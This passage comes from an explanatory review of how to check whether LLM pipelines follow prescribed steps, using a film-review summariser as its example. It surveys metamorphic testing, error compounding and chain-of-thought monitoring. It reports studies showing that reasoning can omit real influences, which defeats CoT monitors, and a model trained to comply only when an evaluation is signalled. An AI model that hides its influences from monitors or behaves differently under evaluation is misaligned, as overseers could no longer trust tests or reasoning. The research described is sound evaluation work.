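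Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that a model can need its reasoning to reach an answer even though some influences on the answer don't depend on that reasoning. They had small open models, mainly Qwen3-8B, diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They kept only cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when made to answer immediately, so it couldn't have settled on the answer beforehand and rationalised it. They deleted one fact from the prompt, sampled a thousand or more chains of thought with and without it, and compared how often the model got the diagnosis right.

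If the model is correct with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers in the first condition owe something to that fact. For example, if accuracy is 50% with the fact and 40% without it, R is 20%. Reasoning that reports its main influences should then discuss the fact in at least 20% of the correct answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses on average, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" at least 24%. The reasoning almost never made use of either.

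Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine field went through the written reasoning, shifting it towards one answer or another without appearing as a step. Bürger and colleagues tested whether these facts instead affected the answer directly, after the reasoning was complete. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, inserted the fact into the prompt afterwards and measured how much the answer changed. It moved by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

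The two sets of results are compatible. Decoding a brainteaser takes several consecutive steps of its own, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence a long argument at many points without needing a separate step. Bürger and colleagues suspect that an influence will show up in the reasoning once it requires enough consecutive computation. They tested models only up to 31 billion parameters. Their method also assumes that a fact with a sizeable effect is one of the main influences, which seems reasonable but which the experiment can't establish.

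### Does a summary need the count?

None of these experiments involved writing summaries, so applying the reply to the film pipeline takes some inference. The nearest evidence comes from *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which trained small probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at each point in its reasoning. One task was to say whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence, which requires counting. The probes did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy jumped to 97% for a model trained on the task and 94% for Qwen3-32B, which suggests that the models had no answer until they finished counting.

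For questions about common sense and general knowledge, however, the probes picked up a rough signal of the answer within the first few tokens. This signal was less accurate than the model's direct answer, so Xu and colleagues call it a gist and not a plan. When they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning wherever the early signal was confident, it did so on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the counting ones, and average accuracy across all the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

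The film pipeline involves both kinds of work. Stating that 12 of 20 critics liked the film requires a count. Setting the tone is closer to conveying a gist, since a model given 16 glowing reviews and 4 poor ones hardly needs to count them before writing something favourable. The model could even do both in one paragraph, copying "12 of 20" from the count and basing the tone of the other sentences on its general impression of the reviews.

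The count is therefore more necessary for some films than for others. Deleting the labels and the count, as in the removal test above, would probably leave the tone right for nearly every film with lopsided reviews. For these films the written count is optional, and METR's results give no assurance that the tone came from it. If the same deletion often makes the tone wrong in summaries of closely split films, it is much more plausible that the counting determines the tone of those summaries.

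A hidden bias in labelling also matters most when the reviews are closely split. A film's reputation or a famous critic's name could affect how the model labels an ambiguous review, much as the patient's sex affected the diagnoses, and the trace would show only an ordinary label. One biased label wouldn't change the majority in a 16 to 4 split, but two can reverse it in an 11 to 9 split. The pipeline would then count the labels correctly and write a summary that matches the count but reports the wrong majority.

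## The view that a pipeline should be judged by how its output responds to its input

To test whether a famous critic's name affects the label on a review, an experimenter could replace it with an unknown critic's name and run the pipeline again. If the label reliably changes with the name, the name is influencing the label in a way the instructions don't call for. This test doesn't require reading the model's reasoning or examining its internal computation. People who hold the third view think such edits are the best way to judge a pipeline, because users depend on its outputs and on how they vary with the input.

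The case for this view is strongest for tasks like summarising, which rarely have one correct output to compare with. Many different paragraphs would fairly describe 12 positive and 8 negative reviews. Software testers call whatever decides whether an output is right an "oracle". Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, list summarisation among the tasks for which a complete oracle is hard to build. According to Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, labelling examples by hand does not solve the problem. Gaining real confidence can take millions of inputs, and teams that build on a ready-made model often have no labelled examples because they needed none for training.

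A procedure determines how some of its outputs must relate to each other. If a pipeline labels each review, counts the labels and bases the summary's tone on the count, shuffling the reviews can't change the count, so it shouldn't change the tone. A tester can check this without knowing what the ideal summary would be.

### Relations in place of right answers

This way of testing began with conventional software. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must equal the shortest distance from *c* to *a*. A tester can run the program both ways, and if the distances differ, at least one is wrong.

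Another of their examples shows why a program needs further testing even after it gives a correct output. A faulty search program skips one entry whenever it moves to the upper half of a sorted list. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it finds 25 in the right place. Searching for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, exposes the fault, because the program reports that neither is in the list.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the formal definition. Let f be the system under test and x₁, …, xₙ two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is an implication

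R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Metamorphic testing checks whether a system's outputs satisfy a relation R_out, as they should whenever its inputs satisfy a relation R_in. For a program that squares numbers, R_in could be x₂ = −x₁, and R_out would then be f(x₂) = f(x₁). The tester edits a source input to make a follow-up input, so that the pair satisfies R_in, then runs the system on both and reports a failure if R_out does not hold. The input to a language model consists of a text and the instructions for handling it, and the tester edits only the text. In the film pipeline, the reviews change and the three numbered instructions stay the same.

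A metamorphic relation is a necessary condition of correctness, as Zheng and colleagues put it. A violation means something is wrong, but a pass does not show that either output is right. For example, a program that returned 7 for every number would satisfy the squaring relation.

### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language software with CheckList, a method and toolkit that includes two types of metamorphic test. An invariance test edits the input in a way that should leave the output unchanged, such as replacing one person's name with another. A directional test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make its sentiment more positive.

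Google's commercial sentiment service failed 15.1% of the tests that swapped people's names. Adding a negative phrase to a tweet raised the service's sentiment score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. These results date from 2019 and are weak evidence about current models, but they came from a product that companies were already paying for. In a separate study, the team behind another commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList, although they had already tested the model extensively.

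CheckList treats the system as a black box, so the same tests can compare systems that work differently. A developer could use one set of edits on a stepwise prompt, a prompt chain and an enforced procedure, or on the same pipeline before and after a model upgrade.

### Four relations for the film pipeline

The film procedure implies relations of both types. Let P be the number of positive labels and N the number of negative ones. The first step labels each review separately and the second adds up the labels, so P and N don't depend on the order of the reviews. The third step matches the tone to the count, so the tone should become more favourable as the positive share, P / (P + N), rises. For the starting example of 12 positive and 8 negative reviews, this gives:

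| Edit to the reviews | Count under the procedure | Expected tone |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 12–8 | Still mildly favourable |
| Paraphrase each one, keeping its verdict | 12–8 | Still mildly favourable |
| Delete six positive reviews | 6–8 | Mildly unfavourable |
| Add a text that isn't a review of the film | 12–8 | Still mildly favourable |

The third edit is a directional test because it lowers the positive share from 60% to 43%. The other three are invariance tests. All four tests concern only the summary's tone and any numbers it reports. The rest of the summary may also change when six reviews are deleted, because this removes whatever those critics said about the acting or the plot.

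The last relation depends on how one reads the instructions, which tell the model to label each review positive or negative but don't mention texts that aren't reviews. If the extra text is a train timetable, the sensible reading is that the model should leave it out of the count. But if it is a positive review of a different film, a model that counts 13 to 8 has arguably done what the prompt asked. A failure could then reveal a gap in the instructions, which is also worth finding.

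### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues studied such relations in language models on a much larger scale. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks. The catalogue includes 17 relations for summarisation, but the researchers didn't test that task. They implemented 36 relations for four others: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one statement follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2.

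A companion paper, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), describes the software that ran the tests and gives an example with GPT-4o. The model was given a short passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. The passage doesn't answer this, and the model correctly replied "unknown". When the software added extra spaces to the text, the model replied "cirque". For free-text answers, the software by default treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity score is above 0.8.

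On average, the relations failed in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%. Three of the relations resemble those for the film pipeline. Shuffling sentences caused failures in 14% of tests, paraphrasing in 17% and adding a random sentence at the end in 11%. None of the 36 relations matches the deletion test.

Failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The relation with the highest rate required the answer to change. It swaps two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, and the model should then name the reverse relationship. Cho and colleagues recommend this relation as finding many faults with few false alarms, although they suspect that the task produced extra failures because it allows several correct answers.

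False alarms were common. The researchers examined more than 900 reported failures by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. If 62% of all reported failures were real, the 18% failure rate would mean real faults in about 11% of tests. This estimate is rough because the sample gave every combination of model, task and relation equal weight. The share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70% between relations and tasks.

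Most false alarms arose because the edit changed the text too much or too little. One edit meant to imitate a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made the question almost impossible to answer. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for making edits that preserve meaning, used a judge model to measure how often they succeed. Formatting changes were judged to keep the meaning every time, but changes to individual words only 74% of the time. Shuffling the film reviews is therefore a safer test than paraphrasing them, since a paraphrase can make a lukewarm verdict sound favourable.

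Other false alarms occurred because the similarity score sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a differently worded reply that meant the same thing. This problem is likely to be worse for summaries, which are longer and vary more in wording. Testing film summaries also requires a measurement model to convert the text into a number for tone, and that model's mistakes would look like mistakes by the pipeline.

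The tests also missed many faults. The datasets included correct answers, so the researchers could check the model's answer to each source input. In about 27% of tests, the relation held even though the answer to the source input was wrong. In another 11%, the relation failed even though that answer was right, which usually means the edit exposed a fault that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed.

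### Why stability alone is a bad target

Most relations in the catalogue require the output to stay the same. A developer who tried only to reduce failures on those relations could end up with a pipeline that ignores its input. The pipeline that writes a mildly favourable summary of every film would pass three of the four film tests and fail only the deletion test.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for this kind of false stability in programming. They took 50 problems from the practice site LeetCode, edited the descriptions in up to ten cumulative steps and had six models write a total of 11,853 Python solutions. One set of edits deleted more and more of the description. Another altered the task by changing a single pivotal word, such as "max" to "min". They ran every solution against the tests for the original problem, so a solution that passed still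 solved the old task.

When the researchers deleted 90% of the prompt, 85% of solutions still passed. When they flipped a word so that the task changed, only 54% failed the original tests, which they counted as reacting to the change. The models were thus very stable under both kinds of edit, although their output should have changed when the task did. Much of this stability came from the function's descriptive name, which the edits had left in place. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral name, the pass rate after heavy deletion fell to 65%. Similarly, if the review pipeline's prompt names a well-known film, the summary may hardly change when most of the reviews are removed.

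Both headline figures need some caution. The deletion rule, as the paper describes it, removes 10% of the remaining words at each step, but ten such steps would leave about 35% of the prompt, not 10%. The familiar solution is also a reasonable guess when a prompt is badly damaged, and the models had to produce code, so they could not ask for the missing details. Some of the apparent reactions behind the 54% figure were probably ordinary failures, because the models failed around 8% to 15% of the problems even before any edit. But a correct solution to an altered problem might sometimes pass the old tests, which would hide a real reaction.

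Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, avoided marking answers against the wrong task. They edited the formal versions of logic puzzles, for example by changing "greater than" to "less than", and used a solver to work out the new answers. When the answer had changed, seven small open models still gave the old one 16% to 42% of the time on one set of puzzles and 3% to 24% of the time on another. Some of these may be reasoning errors that happened to produce the old answer.

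The same experiments show that average accuracy can stay nearly constant while individual results change. With edits that preserved the correct answer, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the first set of puzzles went from 81.2% before editing to 82.1% after one edit. But the model switched between right and wrong on 16% of the edited puzzles, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. Similarly, a developer who shuffles the reviews of 100 films could find the same average tone before and after, even though many individual summaries had changed.

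Ismailov and Asanova conclude that evaluations should reward models for staying steady under harmless edits and adapting to meaningful ones. This means reporting invariance and directional results separately. The pipeline that is always mildly favourable would score 100% on the invariance tests and zero on the directional tests, and a single combined score would make it look mediocre instead of useless.

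### Whether behaviour is enough

A pipeline could pass all four film tests without labelling or counting anything. It could form a general impression of the reviews and take the tone from that. Shuffling and paraphrasing leave the impression much the same, a train timetable does not affect it, and deleting six positive reviews makes it less favourable. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, borrow the term "equifinality" from the behavioural sciences for cases where different processes reach the same outcome, such as when two negotiators win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) notes that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, although a difference in behaviour does imply a difference in mechanism.

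Cherep and colleagues respond by designing further tests on which the rival processes would behave differently. For the film pipeline, a tester could add exclamation marks and emphatic adverbs to the 12 positive reviews and leave the negative ones alone. The count stays at 12 to 8, so the output's tone should stay the same if the pipeline follows the procedure, but would probably become more favourable if it goes by general impression. The catalogue of 191 relations includes these edits for sentiment scoring, where they should make the score stronger. Because the correct response depends on the procedure, the edit can help show whether the pipeline follows it.

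But a test like this rules out only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. A model might keep an accurate tally internally, ignore the labels it wrote and still respond correctly to every edit. Defenders of behavioural testing can reply that a difference with no effect on any output matters to auditors but not to people who use the summaries. Cherep and colleagues want to examine behaviour beyond final outputs, including the sequence of actions that an agent takes, which is part of its trace.

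Studying the model's internal computation might distinguish such processes, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss.

A failed relation also gives little help in finding the fault. In conventional software, a failing test points to a place in the code, but Terragni observes that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters. If the summary stays favourable after the tester deletes six positive reviews, the model may have mislabelled the remaining reviews, miscounted the labels, ignored the count or relied on the film's reputation.

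The tester can narrow this down by applying the same relation to the intermediate results. After the deletion, the trace should contain 14 labels and a count of 6 to 8. If it does, and the tone hasn't changed, the fault is in the last step. This works well, but the test loses part of its original appeal because it now requires the trace. Some uses don't require a diagnosis. For example, Terragni recommends running a set of relations whenever the model or the prompt changes and watching for a rise in the failure rate.

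A more serious worry is that a pipeline may pass on the tested edits and fail on others. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a version of this for tests of whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Any evaluation covers a finite set of interactions, and two models can behave identically on all of them but differently elsewhere. If models can also detect signs that they are being evaluated, good results show only that a model complies under evaluation. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and it behaved differently when the signal was only implicit. A film pipeline could have the same problem without detecting tests. It may handle 20 short reviews well in every test and then rely on a general impression when it receives 200 long ones.

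Metamorphic testing partly solves this problem because, unlike tests with labelled examples, it needs no correct answers and can run on live inputs. Chen and colleagues intended their method for software already in use as well as software in development. Each time the pipeline receives a new film, it can summarise the reviews twice, in two different orders, and alert a person if the tones disagree. This at least doubles the number of model calls, but it tests the pipeline on the inputs that matter, which don't look like a test. The deletion relation is harder to use in this way, because someone has to know which reviews are positive before deleting them. If the test relies on the pipeline's own labels, any labelling mistakes will also distort the test.

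## Whether models can carry out long procedures step by step

A pipeline that takes no shortcuts can still fail on a long list of reviews, even when the instructions are complete and each step is easy, because every extra review is another chance to make a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). The developer of a prompted pipeline has already done the planning, so the model only has to execute the plan.

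### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then

pⁿ.

To find the length it completes half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of 20 correct steps | Chance of 200 correct steps |
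|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 12% | about 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 98% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.8% | 98% |

When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete procedures ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy has this effect, but it looks like a small gain on a single-step test. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests can understate the pace of AI progress.

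The formula gives the chance that all 20 labels in the film procedure are right, which may matter to an auditor. It doesn't give the chance that the summary is right, because a mildly favourable summary still fits if one label is wrong.

### Keeping a running total

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers, add them to a running total and report the new total. The words served as the plan, and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed.

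They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn without letting them reason. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that share would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

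The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two numbers. They got worse when they had to keep a running total while looking numbers up. Updating a tally after every film review is a similar task, which a pipeline can avoid by writing all its labels first and counting them afterwards.

Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake didn't count against every later turn. Accuracy still fell over time, which could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To separate these two effects, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

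Both explanations were partly right. Even with a flawless history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and they did worse as the history contained more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, flawless history almost perfectly, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier wrong answers self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of a text, because a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

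Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers rather than plausible continuations of the text. Another is that the conversation did not keep their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn more independently. Two simpler remedies were less consistent. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window. Showing models only the most recent turns helped more, because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. Labelling film reviews needs even less of the conversation, since no label depends on the others.

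Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of failed agent runs. They estimated by hand that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough, because an agent may repeat a bad search for lack of an alternative rather than because of self-conditioning.

### How far reasoning models got

In another test, the model received all the words at once and had to return only the final total. Without reasoning, none of the models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could handle more than about six words. Sinha and colleagues then searched for the longest list on which each reasoning model was right at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

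If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per word and Gemini's about 99.81%. That difference of less than 0.2 percentage points is enough to make GPT-5's list 18 times as long as Gemini's.

A model could get the right total without adding the numbers one by one, because their order doesn't affect the sum. Sinha and colleagues note that a model could in principle learn to add the whole list in parallel, and they repeated the test with multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but could multiply substantially more with it.

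Some models also did not follow the first experiment's instruction to give only the total. Qwen3-8B, for example, often wrote out the sum in the space reserved for the answer, which gave it room to calculate. Sinha and colleagues counted these answers as errors.

### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues used tasks that look more like the numbered instructions in a prompt. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and every step defines a new variable from earlier ones, such as S3 = S1 + S2 and then S4 = S3 − S2. The prompt told the model to execute the steps in order, skip none and return the last value. They tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with about a trillion parameters, on 55,000 procedures of 5 to 95 steps. On average, the models' first answers were correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones.

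Besides length, reliance on earlier results made procedures harder. Average accuracy was about 24 percentage points lower when steps could call on variables from up to seven steps earlier than when they used only the most recent results. Counting the labels in the film pipeline likewise requires the model to go back over labels it wrote much earlier.

The type of arithmetic mattered even more, with accuracy about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Some of that gap probably has little to do with following procedures. Repeated multiplication produced numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and Panda and colleagues compared answers to three decimal places, so a model that carried out every step but rounded along the way would be marked wrong.

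The outputs show several kinds of failure:

- **No usable answer.** The share of outputs with an answer in the required format fell by about 25 points between 5 and 95 steps.
- **Too few steps.** For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with exactly the prescribed number of steps fell by 54 points, almost entirely because it wrote too few.
- **An answer before the work.** In one example, Mistral 7B answered 12, worked through the steps correctly to reach 8, and then gave 12 as its answer again.
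- **No recovery.** Accepting a correct answer anywhere in the output, instead of only the first answer, made almost no difference to average accuracy.

Mistral wrote correct steps, but they had no effect on its answer. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, had the highest overall accuracy, 60%, but often answered almost immediately without writing out the steps. This is partly because the prompt asked for every intermediate step but also said that the output must contain only the answer. GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, so it may have worked through the steps outside its final output.

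In one of the example procedures, no later step uses the value of S6, so a model could skip S6 or get it wrong and still return the correct answer.

### Why the average does not follow the formula

If the constant-error formula described these results, 63% accuracy over 5 steps would mean that p is the fifth root of 0.63, or about 91.2% per step. Since 95 steps is 19 times as long, the predicted accuracy would be

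0.63¹⁹ ≈ 0.00015,

or 0.015%. The actual figure, 20%, is more than a thousand times higher.

The main reason is probably that the average combines models of very different strength. Across all the procedures, accuracy ranged from 1.5% for Mistral 7B to 60% for GPT-OSS-120B. If a third of the models always failed and the rest got each step right 99% of the time, average accuracy would be 63% at 5 steps and 26% at 95, close to what Panda and colleagues found. The weak models lower the average at every length, but applying the formula to that average treats their failures as a high error rate in all the models, which then compounds with each step. For any mixture of models that each follow the formula exactly, the average at 95 steps will be at least 0.015%, and usually far higher.

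A single model may do addition well and division badly, or get some answers wrong because of their format, however short the procedure. Errors at different steps are also not independent. A model that has kept track of its variables for 50 steps is probably working on one of the easier procedures, so it is more likely than average to get the next step right. Some errors don't affect the final answer because no later step uses the wrong value.

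These effects make average accuracy fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Self-conditioning has the opposite effect, because each mistake makes the next one more likely. Extrapolating from one short test could therefore overestimate or underestimate how long a procedure a model can manage, so developers should test the model at several lengths on the actual task.

### When the prompt contains the algorithm

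In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported a more surprising failure by reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

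The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy dropped to nearly zero at around eight disks or a little more. The researchers then added a complete algorithm for the puzzle to the prompt, expecting this to help because following a solution should take less work than finding one. Accuracy didn't improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks.

A constant error rate per move can produce a collapse this sudden, without any sudden loss of ability. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of making them all correctly. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size would then succeed 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% of the time as disks are added one by one. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, much as a constant error rate would predict.

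But the error rate was not constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five disks. If "almost perfect" means it solved 95% of attempts, it made each move correctly about 99.8% of the time. At that rate, its first mistake in longer puzzles would typically come after about 400 moves. With eight disks, however, the models' first mistake typically came by about move 50. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

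The test with the algorithm is also weaker evidence about following instructions than it appears. The prompt allowed the models to use the algorithm but did not require it, and the researchers scored only the moves. The result was similar for a second puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap sides. But the algorithm for that puzzle tries possible moves and backtracks when they fail, so carrying it out can take many more steps than there are moves in the solution.

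### The replies to Apple

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the models had reached their output length limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that, and suggests that they chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Whatever the cause, a prompted pipeline that stops early has still failed to carry out the procedure.

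Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early in the solution, which a limit on total length can't explain. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports them on this point, since the models it tested had 30,000 tokens and never ran out.

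In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each set continuing from the last. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This makes output length an unlikely explanation, although the model had to work out how to continue from the middle of a puzzle, which may be harder than following an algorithm from the start. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

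Lawsen's second objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, was clearly right. In another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original paper counted these cases as failures by the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases and noted that models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

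When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty when the steps differ.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than list all 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. This shows that the models could write the algorithm as code, but not whether they could carry out its steps themselves. In the film pipeline, a short program could do only part of the work, because it can count the labels but can't determine whether a review is positive.

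### Rules that contradict familiar ones

In the tests so far, the instructions agreed with what models had already learned. A plus sign meant addition, and the Tower of Hanoi had its usual rules. Real instructions sometimes differ from common usage. For example, a magazine might want its pipeline to label any review with three stars out of five as negative, while a model may have learned from other reviews that three stars is mixed or mildly positive.

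Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such conflicts in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. They gave 11 models short programs in a simple C-like language, along with complete rules for how each symbol behaves. In the first version, the symbols had their usual meanings. In the second, characters from a rarely used ancient script replaced the symbols. In the third, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition.

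One task was to give the final values of the program's variables. Another was to write a full trace, listing every rule in order and the values after each step. These are the results of the four best models on the simplest programs, with the more detailed of two rule systems:

| Model | Final values, usual symbols | Final values, unfamiliar symbols | Final values, swapped symbols | Full trace, usual symbols |
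|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% | 32% |

These models had little trouble with unfamiliar symbols, so they could apply rules they knew only from the prompt. Most did much worse when a familiar symbol had a new meaning. Nearly all could match each rule to a description in plain English, so they had not simply misread the rules. Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 25% to 77% on the usual symbols, but the model scored only 2% on the swapped ones.

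Swapping the symbols barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro on simple programs. On much longer and more complicated software-generated programs, its accuracy fell from 69% with the usual symbols to 39% with the swapped ones. A model may therefore follow an unusual rule in a short test but go back to the familiar one in a longer task. A developer testing the magazine's three-star rule would benefit from trying long batches of reviews as well as single ones.

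Gemini gave the right final values for 99% of the programs but a correct trace for only 32%. QwQ gave the right values for 98% and no correct traces. Writing the trace is a harder task, and one wrong rule number makes the whole trace wrong. Still, the gap matters for procedural faithfulness because a model can often reach the correct result without being able to produce an accurate record of the prescribed steps.

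### Many instructions at once

Prompts also contain instructions that apply at the same time. The film pipeline might have to stay under 100 words, avoid spoilers, name the director and never quote a critic. If a model follows each of ten such instructions 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it will follow all ten about 60% of the time.

IFScale, a benchmark that Jaroslawicz and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models can write a business report that includes up to 500 specified keywords. With all 500, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them, and models tended to favour instructions that came earlier in the list. Including a keyword is easy, so the difficulty comes from the number of instructions. But leaving out one keyword doesn't affect the others, whereas skipping the labelling step would affect the rest of the procedure.

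Comparing prompts with different numbers of instructions can be misleading if the task changes too. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) describes two benchmarks that avoid this by adding instructions to a fixed task description. Software checks whether the output follows each instruction, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement. A developer could test the film pipeline this way by adding one requirement at a time to the prompt and using the same set of reviews each time.

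### Newer models

These experiments used weaker models than people use now, so current systems probably fail less often. Tests from late 2026 show that models still have trouble with long tasks, although the models in those tests mostly had to choose their own steps.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on long computer tasks made up of several segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. After six segments, 47% of Claude's runs and 16% of GLM's were still successful. The average is calculated in a way that guarantees a perfect fit to the constant-error formula, so these figures show how small differences compound but not whether the error rate stays the same from one segment to the next.

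In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to set off another. GPT-6 Astra's score on one task fell to about a fifth of its initial level when the chain of events grew to 13 steps. It fell much less when the model worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The number of steps a model can manage therefore depends partly on the software around it, and a developer who changes the model or the software needs to measure that number again.

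## Whether the final output depends on the intermediate steps

A model can carry out every step and still give an answer that doesn't depend on them, as Mistral 7B did when it reached 8 in its steps and then answered 12. A reader can see that mismatch in the trace. When the steps and the answer agree, the trace alone doesn't show whether the answer depends on the steps, so a tester has to change the steps and check whether the answer changes too. Somov and colleagues did this with 12 models on four tasks to find out whether people can steer a model's decision by editing the checklist or template it fills in first.

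### Editing the checklist but not the question

In each task, a fixed rule C gives the right decision Y for any intermediate result M, and the input X stays the same throughout.

| Task | Input X | Intermediate result M | Decision Y |
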